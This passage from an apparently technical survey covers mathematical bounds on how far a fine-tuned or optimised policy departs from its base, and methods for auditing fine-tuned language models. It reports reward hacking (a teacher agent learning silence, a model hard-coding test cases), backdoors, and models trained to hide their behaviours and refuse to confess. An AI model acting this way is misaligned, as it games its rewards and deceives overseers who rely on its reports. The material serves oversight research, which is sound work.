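He also proves the converse, that every controller that achieves this, including one trained with no base in mind, is equivalent to a linear base plus a stable residual. For an auditor, being able to write a system as a base plus a residual is therefore weak evidence of safety. The theorem guarantees that c is greater than zero but gives no value for it. A drone that recovers from a tilt of a hundredth of a degree and crashes at one degree would satisfy the definition. Furieri suggests combining the method with techniques that estimate the size of the safe region.

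### The cost of a tight bound

The simplest guarantee so far is the clip at 0.1, which requires no knowledge of the residual. It is useful only if good actions lie close to the base's actions, and there is some evidence that they may not.

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used one demonstration of each of ten simulated household tasks, and the resulting policy succeeded 33.5% of the time. It usually approached the right object but fumbled the grasp. They then froze this policy and used reinforcement learning to train a small residual network on top of it, which raised the average success rate to 91.2%. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose from 33.5% to 73.5%.

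Kowshik and colleagues chose not to limit the correction. Their residual network receives the base's proposed action and outputs a complete replacement, which training initially pushes to match the proposal. They argue that a bounded correction would keep the robot within a fixed distance of the proposal in every state, and that there may not be a good action that close when the base was trained on one demonstration.

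To illustrate this, they examined one critical moment in a simulated task. Each action is a sequence of ten commands with seven numbers each, and their network keeps all 70 numbers between −1 and 1. They drew 33 actions from each of several methods and measured the distance to the nearest action drawn from the base. Two methods that stay close to the base had distances of 0.02 and 0.11, and both failed. The unrestricted residual had a distance of 4.54, and the robot succeeded. A correction limited to 0.1 on each of the 70 numbers could move the action by at most 0.1 × √70, or about 0.84, so it could never have reached the successful action.

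This example covers one state in one task, and the researchers did not train the same residual under both tight and loose bounds. Another of their results suggests that staying near the base need not reduce performance much. A rival method, DICE-RL, discourages departures from the base unless they appear to improve the outcome, and it averaged 89.3% on the same ten tasks. But DICE-RL does this through a penalty during training, which does not guarantee a limit on how far the finished system can depart from its base.

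A limit on a correction's effect avoids the problem because it can allow a large correction that helps, as the Lyapunov condition allowed −0.6x. But applying such a limit requires predicting the effect, and no one has a verified model of a robot hand grasping a coffee pot in a cluttered kitchen. Without such a model, engineers can still enforce a limit on the correction's size, but they risk excluding actions the robot needs.

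### Bounding the gap between two networks

An engineer can clip a correction that a network adds to a command. Changing the weights of a network leaves nothing to clip, because the change acts through every later layer. Differential verification deals with this case by proving that two networks f and f′ with different weights stay close,

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every input x in a region X.

Researchers developed it mainly for compression. A company that rounds a network's weights to fit it on a small chip wants to know that the network's outputs have hardly changed.

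Ordinary verification tools give loose bounds on the difference between two networks because they examine one network at a time. For example, suppose an old single-neuron network computes ReLU(2x − 1) and a new one computes ReLU(2.1x − 1), where x lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The old output ranges from 0 to 1 and the new one from 0 to 1.1. These ranges alone don't rule out the new output being 0 while the old one is 1, or 1.1 while the old one is 0, so the new output minus the old one could be anything from −1 to 1.1.

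Neither extreme can happen, because both networks receive the same x. Before the ReLU, the new value exceeds the old one by 0.1x, which is between 0 and 0.1. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or increases the distance between them, so the gap after the ReLU is also between 0 and 0.1. This range is about 20 times narrower, and it is exact because the gap is 0 at x = 0 and 0.1 at x = 1.

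Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, turned this reasoning into a tool that works through two networks in parallel, one layer at a time. For a connection with old weight W and new weight W′, the gap it passes on is

W′ × (gap so far) + (W′ − W) × (old neuron's value).

Suppose the next weight in the example is 3 in the old network and 3.2 in the new one. The gap is then at most 3.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, and it again reaches this bound at x = 1. If we computed each network's range separately, we could only conclude that the gap is between −3 and 3.52.

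The second term in the formula contains the old neuron's value, so the tool can't bound the effect of a weight change from the change alone. It also has to bound the base's activations, as with a LoRA adapter. Differential verification takes much less computation than two separate analyses, but it still has to analyze the whole base.

If the bound is too loose to prove the property, ReluDiff splits the input region and tries again on each part. It splits the range of the input variable that most affects the difference between the networks, which may not be the one that most affects their outputs. It also tests sample inputs for a counterexample. The tool can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

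Paulsen and colleagues first tested whether tools could prove that a network behaves the same as itself, which any tool for comparing networks ought to be able to do. ReluDiff did this in under a second. ReluVal, a leading tool for single networks, ran out of time after several hours, and another, DeepPoly, could not do it with any amount of time. ReluDiff also proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing human activity from sensor data, while none of the other tools proved more than 413. ReluDiff's failure to prove the remaining 97 does not by itself mean that they are false.

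ReluDiff becomes imprecise at neurons whose input may be either positive or negative, because it often replaces a formula in terms of the network's inputs with two fixed numbers there. The resulting errors grow from layer to layer. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) reduces them in two ways. It bounds the gap at such a neuron with sloping planes instead of flat ones, so the bound still depends on the inputs. It also represents some of the uncertain gaps with their own symbols, so that part of the error cancels when the same gap reaches a later neuron by two routes with opposite signs.

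Their worked example is a network with two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2, and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The new version has every weight rounded to a whole number.

| Method | Proved range of the gap | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds on each network | −21.83 to 21.12 | 42.95 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 | 5.67 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping planes only | −1.97 to 1.42 | 3.39 |
| NeuroDiff, planes and extra symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 | 2.83 |

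All four rows describe the same pair of networks, so the improvement comes entirely from better analysis. On a collection of 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate. It could also prove many of the same properties over much larger input regions.

A proved gap is useful when the base meets its requirement with some margin. If someone has verified that a neural controller halves the drift at each step, and a differential proof shows that an update changes its command by less than 0.1 for every state in the operating range, then the calculation at the start of this section applies and the drift settles within 0.2. For a classifier, the auditor needs to know the margin between the top two scores. If an update can change each score by up to 0.1, a margin of more than 0.2 is safe, but a margin of 0.15 could be reversed. If the old network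 makes a mistake with a wide margin, a small proved gap guarantees that the new network makes the same mistake.

### The distance to language models

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a standard benchmark. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,000 weights. A single 4096 by 4096 matrix in a language model has about 1,300 times as many, and GPT-3 has about 13 million times as many. Approximation errors accumulate with depth, and splitting the input region becomes less practical as the number of inputs rises, so faster computers alone would not extend these proofs to large language models.

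Both tools also require the two networks to have the same structure, as a model with a merged LoRA adapter and its base do. But they handle only networks in which every layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and then applies ReLU. Paulsen and Wang leave other activation functions and layer types to future work. A language model's attention layers multiply activations by other activations, which neither tool can analyze.

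Even with a tool that could handle such a model, an auditor would need a property to prove. A small ε is the right goal for compression, which is supposed to leave behavior unchanged. But fine-tuning is supposed to change behavior, so a useful adapter would fail a test for near-equality on the prompts it was trained for. The auditor would have to require a small gap only on prompts where the model should stay the same, and describe those prompts precisely enough for a proof. A range of sensor readings is easy to write as an interval, but nobody knows how to specify the set of all harmless requests, or of all prompts that might trigger a hidden behavior.

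The control methods have the same difficulty. For the drifting machine, engineers can measure the current state, predict the next one with a model, and identify a number that must stay below a limit. A chat model's equivalent of the state would have to include the user, whose next message no verified model predicts. Only the parts of these methods that don't need a model of the user carry over, such as a hard limit on an agent's permitted actions or a bound on how far an update can shift a chat model's output probabilities.

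## Bounding harm by how far the new policy departs from the base

A trained language model and its base each assign a probability to every possible answer, so an auditor can compare these probabilities without understanding how either network produces them. Suppose an email agent sends a customer's password to a stranger with probability q when it runs on the base and with probability p after further training. A limit on how far the new policy departs from the base also limits p, but how useful that limit is depends heavily on how the auditor measures the departure.

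### Capping the ratio or the average

The stricter measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an action under the new policy π divided by its probability under the base π₀. If this ratio never exceeds β, then adding up the harmful actions gives

p = Σ π(a) ≤ β Σ π₀(a) = βq.

Developers of language models more often limit the KL divergence, the average logarithm of this ratio under the new policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. To turn it into a bound on p, sort all actions into harmful and harmless. Sorting throws away detail, which can only lower the divergence, so

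KL ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The terms that contain only p add up to at least −ln 2, and the term with ln(1 − q) is never negative. That leaves KL ≥ p ln(1/q) − ln 2, or

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

Suppose q is one in a million. If the ratio never exceeds 100, p is at most one in 10,000. If the KL divergence is at most 1 nat, the formula allows p to reach 12%, and solving the earlier inequality exactly only lowers this to 9.5%. A policy can reach 9.5% by making the harmful event 95,000 times more likely and otherwise behaving like the base. Its KL divergence stays at 1 nat because the harmful event still happens less than 10% of the time.

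A safer base helps little if only the KL divergence is limited. When q falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the ratio bound also falls by a factor of a million, but the exact KL bound falls only from 9.5% to 4.3%. With q at one in a million, a developer would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.0004 nats to guarantee that the probability of harm is at most one in 10,000.

### Best-of-n sampling

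In best-of-n sampling, the base generates n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one that a reward function scores highest. The base's weights stay the same, so the residual is only the selection. The system can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the n answers is harmful. If each answer has probability q of being harmful, the probability p that the system returns a harmful answer is at most nq. With 16 answers and q at one in a million, p is at most 16 in a million, even if the reward function favors harmful answers.

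Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out the exact probability of each answer, and it follows from their result that no answer becomes more than n times likelier. They also corrected the formula that other researchers had been using for the KL divergence of best-of-n,

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is an upper bound and can be far above the true value. If the base has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 however large n is, while the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16.

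An auditor who knew only that the KL divergence was at most 1.84 would have to allow for p as high as 18%, more than 10,000 times the limit that the ratio gives for the same system. The gap is this large because the KL divergence limits only an average over answers, while the largest ratio limits every answer. The two measures are still close in size. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences for best-of-n that runs from the KL divergence to the logarithm of the largest ratio, and for n = 16 these bounds run only from 1.84 to 2.77.

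A cap of 16 still leaves room for a large improvement. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n can beat a single answer from the base in up to n/(n + 1) of comparisons, which is 94% for n = 16.

### Quantilizers

To get the highest expected reward that a ratio cap of β allows, a developer raises the probability of the highest-reward action to β times the base's, does the same for the next action, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. These actions make up exactly the top 1/β of the base's distribution. The resulting policy is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to systems that always pick the highest-scoring action.

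Suppose a base picks uniformly among 1,000 stock trades that a human trader might make, one of which would crash the market. A 10% quantilizer picks at random from the 100 trades with the highest expected profit, so its probability of causing a crash is at most 1%, compared with 0.1% for the base. A maximizer would always cause the crash if that trade had the highest expected profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the bound also applies to expected harm, which is at most ten times the base's for a 10% quantilizer and at most a hundred times for a 1% quantilizer.

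Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that this guarantee holds if the stated reward leaves out possible harms but can understate an action's true value by only a limited amount. If the stated reward can miss large benefits and the possible harm is limited, either copying the base or maximizing the reward offers a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In a pinball game, for instance, an agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Agents that maximized the stated reward exploited a flaw like this in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But a 1% quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in a task where a one-legged robot hopped forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than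 imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's agents had to learn the base from samples and could only approximate the quantilizer, so the theorem did not strictly cover them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because the limits restrict good plans along with bad ones. Finding a base is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody inspects the apple picked. But someone has to know that the heap contains few rotten apples, and the paper leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from.

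### Choosing the cap from data

A developer who adopts a ratio cap must also decide how high to set it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cap from a failure rate α that the developer will tolerate. The method starts with a safe policy whose failure rate is already at most α and an optimized policy whose failure rate is unknown.

The first step is to run the safe policy and record the results. Suppose a system proposes familiar or novel recipes for making a molecule. In 1,000 runs, the safe policy proposes a familiar recipe 900 times, with 9 failures, and a novel one 100 times, with 30 failures. Its overall failure rate is 3.9%. The optimized policy would propose novel recipes 80% of the time.

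The second step estimates the optimized policy's failure rate without running it, by reweighting the records. If ℓ is the loss, here 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

average of ℓ under π = average of (π/π₀) · ℓ under π₀.

Each familiar recipe has a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, and each novel one has a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The estimate is (9 × 0.22 + 30 × 8)/1,000, or 24.2%.

If the developer tolerates only 10%, the optimized policy is too risky to use as it is. Prinster and colleagues therefore define a range of policies between the two,

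min(π(a), βπ₀(a)) / ψ,

where ψ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy. The algorithm starts with the smallest β, raises it step by step, and stops before the estimated failure rate exceeds α. As a safety margin, it adds an imaginary record to each estimate, with the worst possible loss and the largest weight. Testing every β and keeping the boldest that looked safe would tend to select one whose failures the data happened to understate.

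Without the margin, the example gives β = 0.9, and the resulting policy proposes novel recipes 31% of the time. The system produces this mixture by rejection sampling. It draws a proposal from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability βπ₀/π (or always, if that exceeds 1), and draws again after a rejection. Here it accepts every familiar recipe and 11% of the novel ones. Rejection sampling avoids calculating ψ, which would be infeasible for a model that can write any sentence.

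The ratio p/q is capped at β/ψ, so an auditor should not use this β directly in p ≤ βq. Even though β is below 1, rescaling makes novel recipes 3.1 times as likely as under the safe policy.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the deployed policy's average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is 24%, slightly weaker than the developer asked for. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the working algorithm approximates them.

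They report three main experiments. The first filtered claims out of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, and kept the share of false claims at or below every target over 25 random splits of the data. It retained at least as many true claims as rival methods. But it tested a related technique, which sets a confidence threshold and does not cap a likelihood ratio.

The second experiment used the cap while a model chose its own training examples from data on robot arms, airfoils and healthcare use. The method held violations of an artificial constraint to the target of 20%, and prediction error still fell. In the third, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simplified imitation of molecule design. Without a cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. A cap with a tolerance above 60% gave slightly better designs than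 no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These tolerances are far above one in a million, and the safety margin means that smaller tolerances require more records. With n equally weighted records, the imaginary failure alone adds 1/(n + 1) to the estimate, so for α at one in a million, the method would need about a million records with no failures before it approved even the safe policy.

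The guarantee also assumes a stationary environment, in which the same kinds of cases keep arriving and an action has the same consequences whichever policy chose it. If users start asking a more capable model riskier questions, the old records no longer represent the cases it handles. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so a 1% failure rate could consist of a 50% failure rate for one patient in 50 and no failures for everyone else.

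### When the base only imitates a trusted policy

Companies that train chat models by reinforcement learning commonly use KL regularization, which lowers the reward by λ times the KL divergence. The optimal policy multiplies each of the base's probabilities by e^(reward/λ) and rescales. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy's likelihood ratio to the base is at most e^(1/λ), or about 22,000 for λ = 0.1, but training isn't guaranteed to find it. The penalty may also use a reference model other than the original base. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence from the best model found so far, because measuring it from the base made performance deteriorate rapidly. A small penalty of that kind doesn't show that the final model is close to the base.

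*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a problem that remains even when a developer measures from the base and enforces the limit perfectly. A policy that stays close to a pretrained language model may not stay close to the people the model learned to imitate. This matters if someone trusts the model as a base because those people would never do a certain harmful thing.

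Suppose the people an imitator learns from never send passwords to strangers, but the imitator, having seen only a finite amount of their behavior, gives this a probability of one in a million. The imitator is still an excellent copy, since the KL divergence from people to imitator is about a millionth of a nat. Yet a new policy within 1 nat of the imitator can send passwords up to 9.5% of the time, and its divergence from the people is infinite because it does something they never do. Safety depends on KL(new policy ‖ people), but training the imitator minimizes KL(people ‖ imitator). *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations alone aren't enough to calculate a divergence in the direction that matters for safety.

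The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows how cheaply a policy can exploit this in a new situation. Their imitator is an ideal one that considers every computable model of the people's behavior. It gives each model a starting weight of 2^(−length), where the length is that of the model's program in bits, and updates the weights as it observes the people. Take any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a limit proportional to

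Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d.

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the reward function, v is the reward the policy has to beat, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant.

The proof takes each model in the imitator's collection and builds a twin that behaves identically until E happens and maximizes reward afterwards. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Observations made before E don't change this ratio, because both models predict them equally well. When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the people starting to maximize reward. A policy that does so has a likelihood ratio of at most 2^Δ against the imitator, and a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, no matter how long it continues. If Δ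 were 100 bits, the total would be at most 69 nats, which over 100,000 actions is less than a thousandth of a nat per action.

A ratio cap of 2^Δ or higher is open to the same attack. More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event it doesn't contain takes a longer program to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

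The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build. It proves that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. The result also matters only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward signal.

Total variation distance, which adds up differences between probabilities, would be a worse measure than KL divergence. A limit of 0.01 would let a policy spend 1% of its time on something a perfect imitator never does. A finite KL divergence at least rules out such actions.

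### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model without chat training, played the student and served as the agent's base. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers found a fixed penalty per token hard to tune, so they built a network that could not exceed a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

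With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. After that, the base predicted silence, so continuing used almost no more. With 10 nats, the teacher moved toward the same behavior but couldn't ensure that every reply was empty.

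GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained base the better teacher 84.7% of the time against the 10-nat agent and 88.7% against the 20-nat agent. These results come from three training runs at each budget, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little.

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can make certain any behavior that the base gives a probability of e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data. If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of the imitator but further than that from the people, though they didn't check this against the data. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximizing policies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward.

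### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three plausible models of the people being imitated give answer A probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40, and give answer B the rest. The cautious imitator uses 0.25 for A and 0.60 for B, and in the remaining 15% of cases it asks a person what to do.

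If the true model of the people is in the set of plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any limit on how far a policy departs from the imitator, in KL divergence or in the ratio, is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the true model stays in the set with high probability if the plausibility threshold is low enough.

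The same earlier work proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. This still allows many requests. For example, the probability could fall as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this imitator. An ensemble of networks could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible models.

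Readers of a LessWrong post about the paper, which shares its title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One noted that a person might reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps that led to it. The paper concedes that its method could limit superhuman ability. Another reader suggested penalizing departures at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation would have to look normal as well as each token. The silent teacher's behavior would then be penalized, because a summary of that conversation would look odd.

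Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to relax this restriction. Their agent is free to maximize reward in familiar situations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's starting beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L. Whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. For example, if L is 1,000 and the agent assigns a 0.3% probability to a new plan leading permanently to −L, the plan's expected value drops to about −2, so the agent defers. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often.

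Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that a mentor is always the first to bring about any sufficiently simple kind of event. The agent relies on the same uncomputable form of reasoning as the 2024 theorem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reaches a comparable result under standard assumptions from learning theory. Its agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and needs to do so in a shrinking fraction of steps.

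### Knowing q and counting whole episodes

Both bounds depend on q, which is too small to observe for the worst events. If a base has no failures on 10,000 test prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on q, and a ratio cap of 100 then guarantees only that p is below 3%. The auditor also has to measure q on the base itself, because evidence that people never do something doesn't show that an imitation of people never does it.

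The value of q also changes with the prompt. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the base give harmful instructions 30% of the time, a cap of 100 on the ratio permits the new policy to give them every time.

The ratio has to cover everything the policy does in an episode, because small departures multiply. Over 1,000 tokens, a cap of 1.01 on each token allows a ratio of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. To keep the whole answer within a cap of 100, the limit per token would have to be 1.0046. KL divergence adds across tokens, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over the same length. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened their conversations without changing the total KL budget, the average divergence per token fell. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

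Quantilizers have the same weakness when they choose one action at a time. A 10% quantilizer can make a particular sequence of six choices a million times more likely. *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of an agent that trades every day, whose risks can multiply if they are correlated from one day to the next. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this by quantilizing over complete policies and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with a finite number of states.

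For a language-model agent, the auditor can calculate the ratio for a recorded episode by multiplying the ratios of all the tokens the agent wrote. Replies from users and tools cancel out, since they are equally likely under both policies given the same history. Enforcing a cap is harder, because rejection sampling can discard a draft but can't take back an email the agent has already sent. The system would have to track the running ratio and restrict each new action to what remains of the cap. Once the agent had used up the cap, it would have to follow the base exactly for the rest of the task.

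## Reading what the residual contains

An auditor who has a cap on the likelihood ratio knows how much more likely, at most, training can have made any action, but not which actions it made more likely. To find out, the auditor has to examine the residual itself. Researchers have tried reading it from the weights, activations and outputs, and have also trained models to describe their own changes. They have tested these methods mostly on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw.

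### A benchmark of hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely used collection of model organisms. It contains 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary transcripts. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the behavior appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained a second adapter to teach each model not to confess, and added the two adapters together. For half of the models, they used a stricter method, KTO, which also penalizes confessions.

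In a comparison of auditing tools, an AI investigator (Claude Haiku 4.5) questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another language model write many different openings for the audited model to continue as raw text, which requires no access to the base or to the model's internals. A method that needs more access should do better than 58.0%.

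Tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three points on the KTO-trained models. Part of the problem was that the investigator agent did not always use what the tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. A tool found features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A low score can therefore mean either that the tool found nothing or that the investigator ignored what the tool found.

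It can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than unmodified Qwen3-14B did.

### Decomposing the weight difference

For a fully fine-tuned model, the weight difference ΔW for a single matrix can contain millions of numbers, far too many to read directly. The singular value decomposition, which Morris and colleagues used to build tiny adapters, rewrites it as

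ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. When activations h reach the layer, the first piece adds σ₁(v₁·h)u₁. So v₁ is the pattern that the change responds to, u₁ is the direction in which it pushes, and σ₁ sets how hard. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, the first piece accounts for 9/11, or 82%, of the squared size of the change.

*Watch the Weights* uses the top directions to monitor the fine-tuned model as it runs. The monitor computes how closely the model's activations align with these directions, and a close match suggests that the model is using something it learned in fine-tuning. The monitor needs no examples of the unknown training data. This is useful against backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, because an auditor's test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. On models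 whose backdoor bypassed their safety training, the monitor stopped up to 100% of attacks, with a false positive rate below 1.2%.

The same decomposition did much worse at classifying updates as harmful or harmless. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.57 to 0.66 for harmful fine-tuning and 0.456 for backdoors. AUC is the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is compatible with the earlier result because a monitor can measure how activations change when the trigger arrives, while a classifier can use only the weights.

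Translating the top directions into words can also mislead. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on adapters trained for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words were the top word for at least one direction in some layer. An auditor who searches that many directions for an expected word will probably find it, whichever adapter they examine.

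### Keeping only the largest piece

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a more active use of the decomposition, called rank truncation. The auditor replaces each ΔW with its first piece alone, which gives

W + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ,

and then questions the resulting model. The hope is that the first piece contains the hidden behavior and that the later pieces contain the training against confession, so that cutting them off leaves a model that will talk. AuditBench suits this idea unusually well, because each of its models is the sum of one adapter for the behavior and another for the concealment.

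In early tests with 15 confession-seeking prompts, an investigator identified the behavior in 85% to 98% of runs on the models trained on synthetic documents. On those trained on transcripts, the range was 18% to 38%, about what ordinary chat achieves. (A second method in the same paper, which amplifies differences in the two models' output scores, did about as well as rank truncation.)

One likely reason for the gap is that the documents described the behavior in words, while the transcripts only demonstrated it. Before the training against confession, the document models admitted their behavior 59% of the time and the transcript models 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't produce a confession the model would never have made. It is also unclear whether the pieces divide up as hoped, because nothing in ordinary training forces separate lessons into separate singular directions. In a model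 with 52 hidden biases, rank truncation revealed none of them with one piece and three with three pieces.

### Predicting harm from an adapter's spectrum

If the singular values and directions of an adapter could predict harm, a company could screen uploaded adapters without running them. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this with 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters trained by supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Eight were trained by DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed, so the model learned to prefer the harmful answer. Six were trained by DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed. Most of the rest were steering vectors converted into adapters.

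For each adapter, Paul measured the size of the change, how evenly it was spread over its directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on these features correctly separated healthy adapters from altered ones in all 11 test cases. Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and compliance with harmful requests was 0.72. The healthy models complied with 11.2% of such requests on average, compared with 26.6% for the models with reversed harmlessness preferences.

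The 0.72 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier gave healthy adapters scores near 0.001 and DPO adapters scores near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects two clusters. All the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and all the altered ones in this comparison from DPO, so the classifier may have learned only to recognize the training method. The adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences also scored as altered, although their models complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. Comparing the two DPO groups removes the difference in training method, and the classifier separated them perfectly too, but with only five test adapters.

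When Paul applied the DPO-trained classifier to adapters made from steering vectors, the AUC was 0.00 because it rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. These adapters had destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text, so they are a poor sample of working attacks, but a screening tool should not pass them. The October 2026 retest of the *Watch the Weights* decomposition found a similar problem with its own detector, whose AUC on backdoors rose from 0.232 to 0.721 once it had backdoored models as a reference. Such detectors seem to need examples of the kind of change they are supposed to catch.

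A language model can also read the residual. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a reviewer model received a one-page summary of each weight change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and none of 80 clean ones, but it also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Those adapters changed only the attention matrices, and a table in the summary covered a different part of each layer, so the table was empty. When given a page comparing the two models' outputs instead, the same reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones.

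### Averaging the change in activations

Activations vary with the prompt, but after narrow training part of the change is nearly constant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in the Activation Differences* exploits this with a very simple method. The auditor runs both models on random text that has nothing to do with the suspected behavior and computes, for each of the first few token positions j,

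δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ),

where h′ comes from the fine-tuned model and h from the base.

One can read δⱼ in two ways. The first is to insert it into the model's activations during a simple word-repetition prompt and see which tokens the model then predicts. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these tokens included "Cake" and "Culinary". The second is to add it to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector, which makes the model write in the style and on the subject of its training data.

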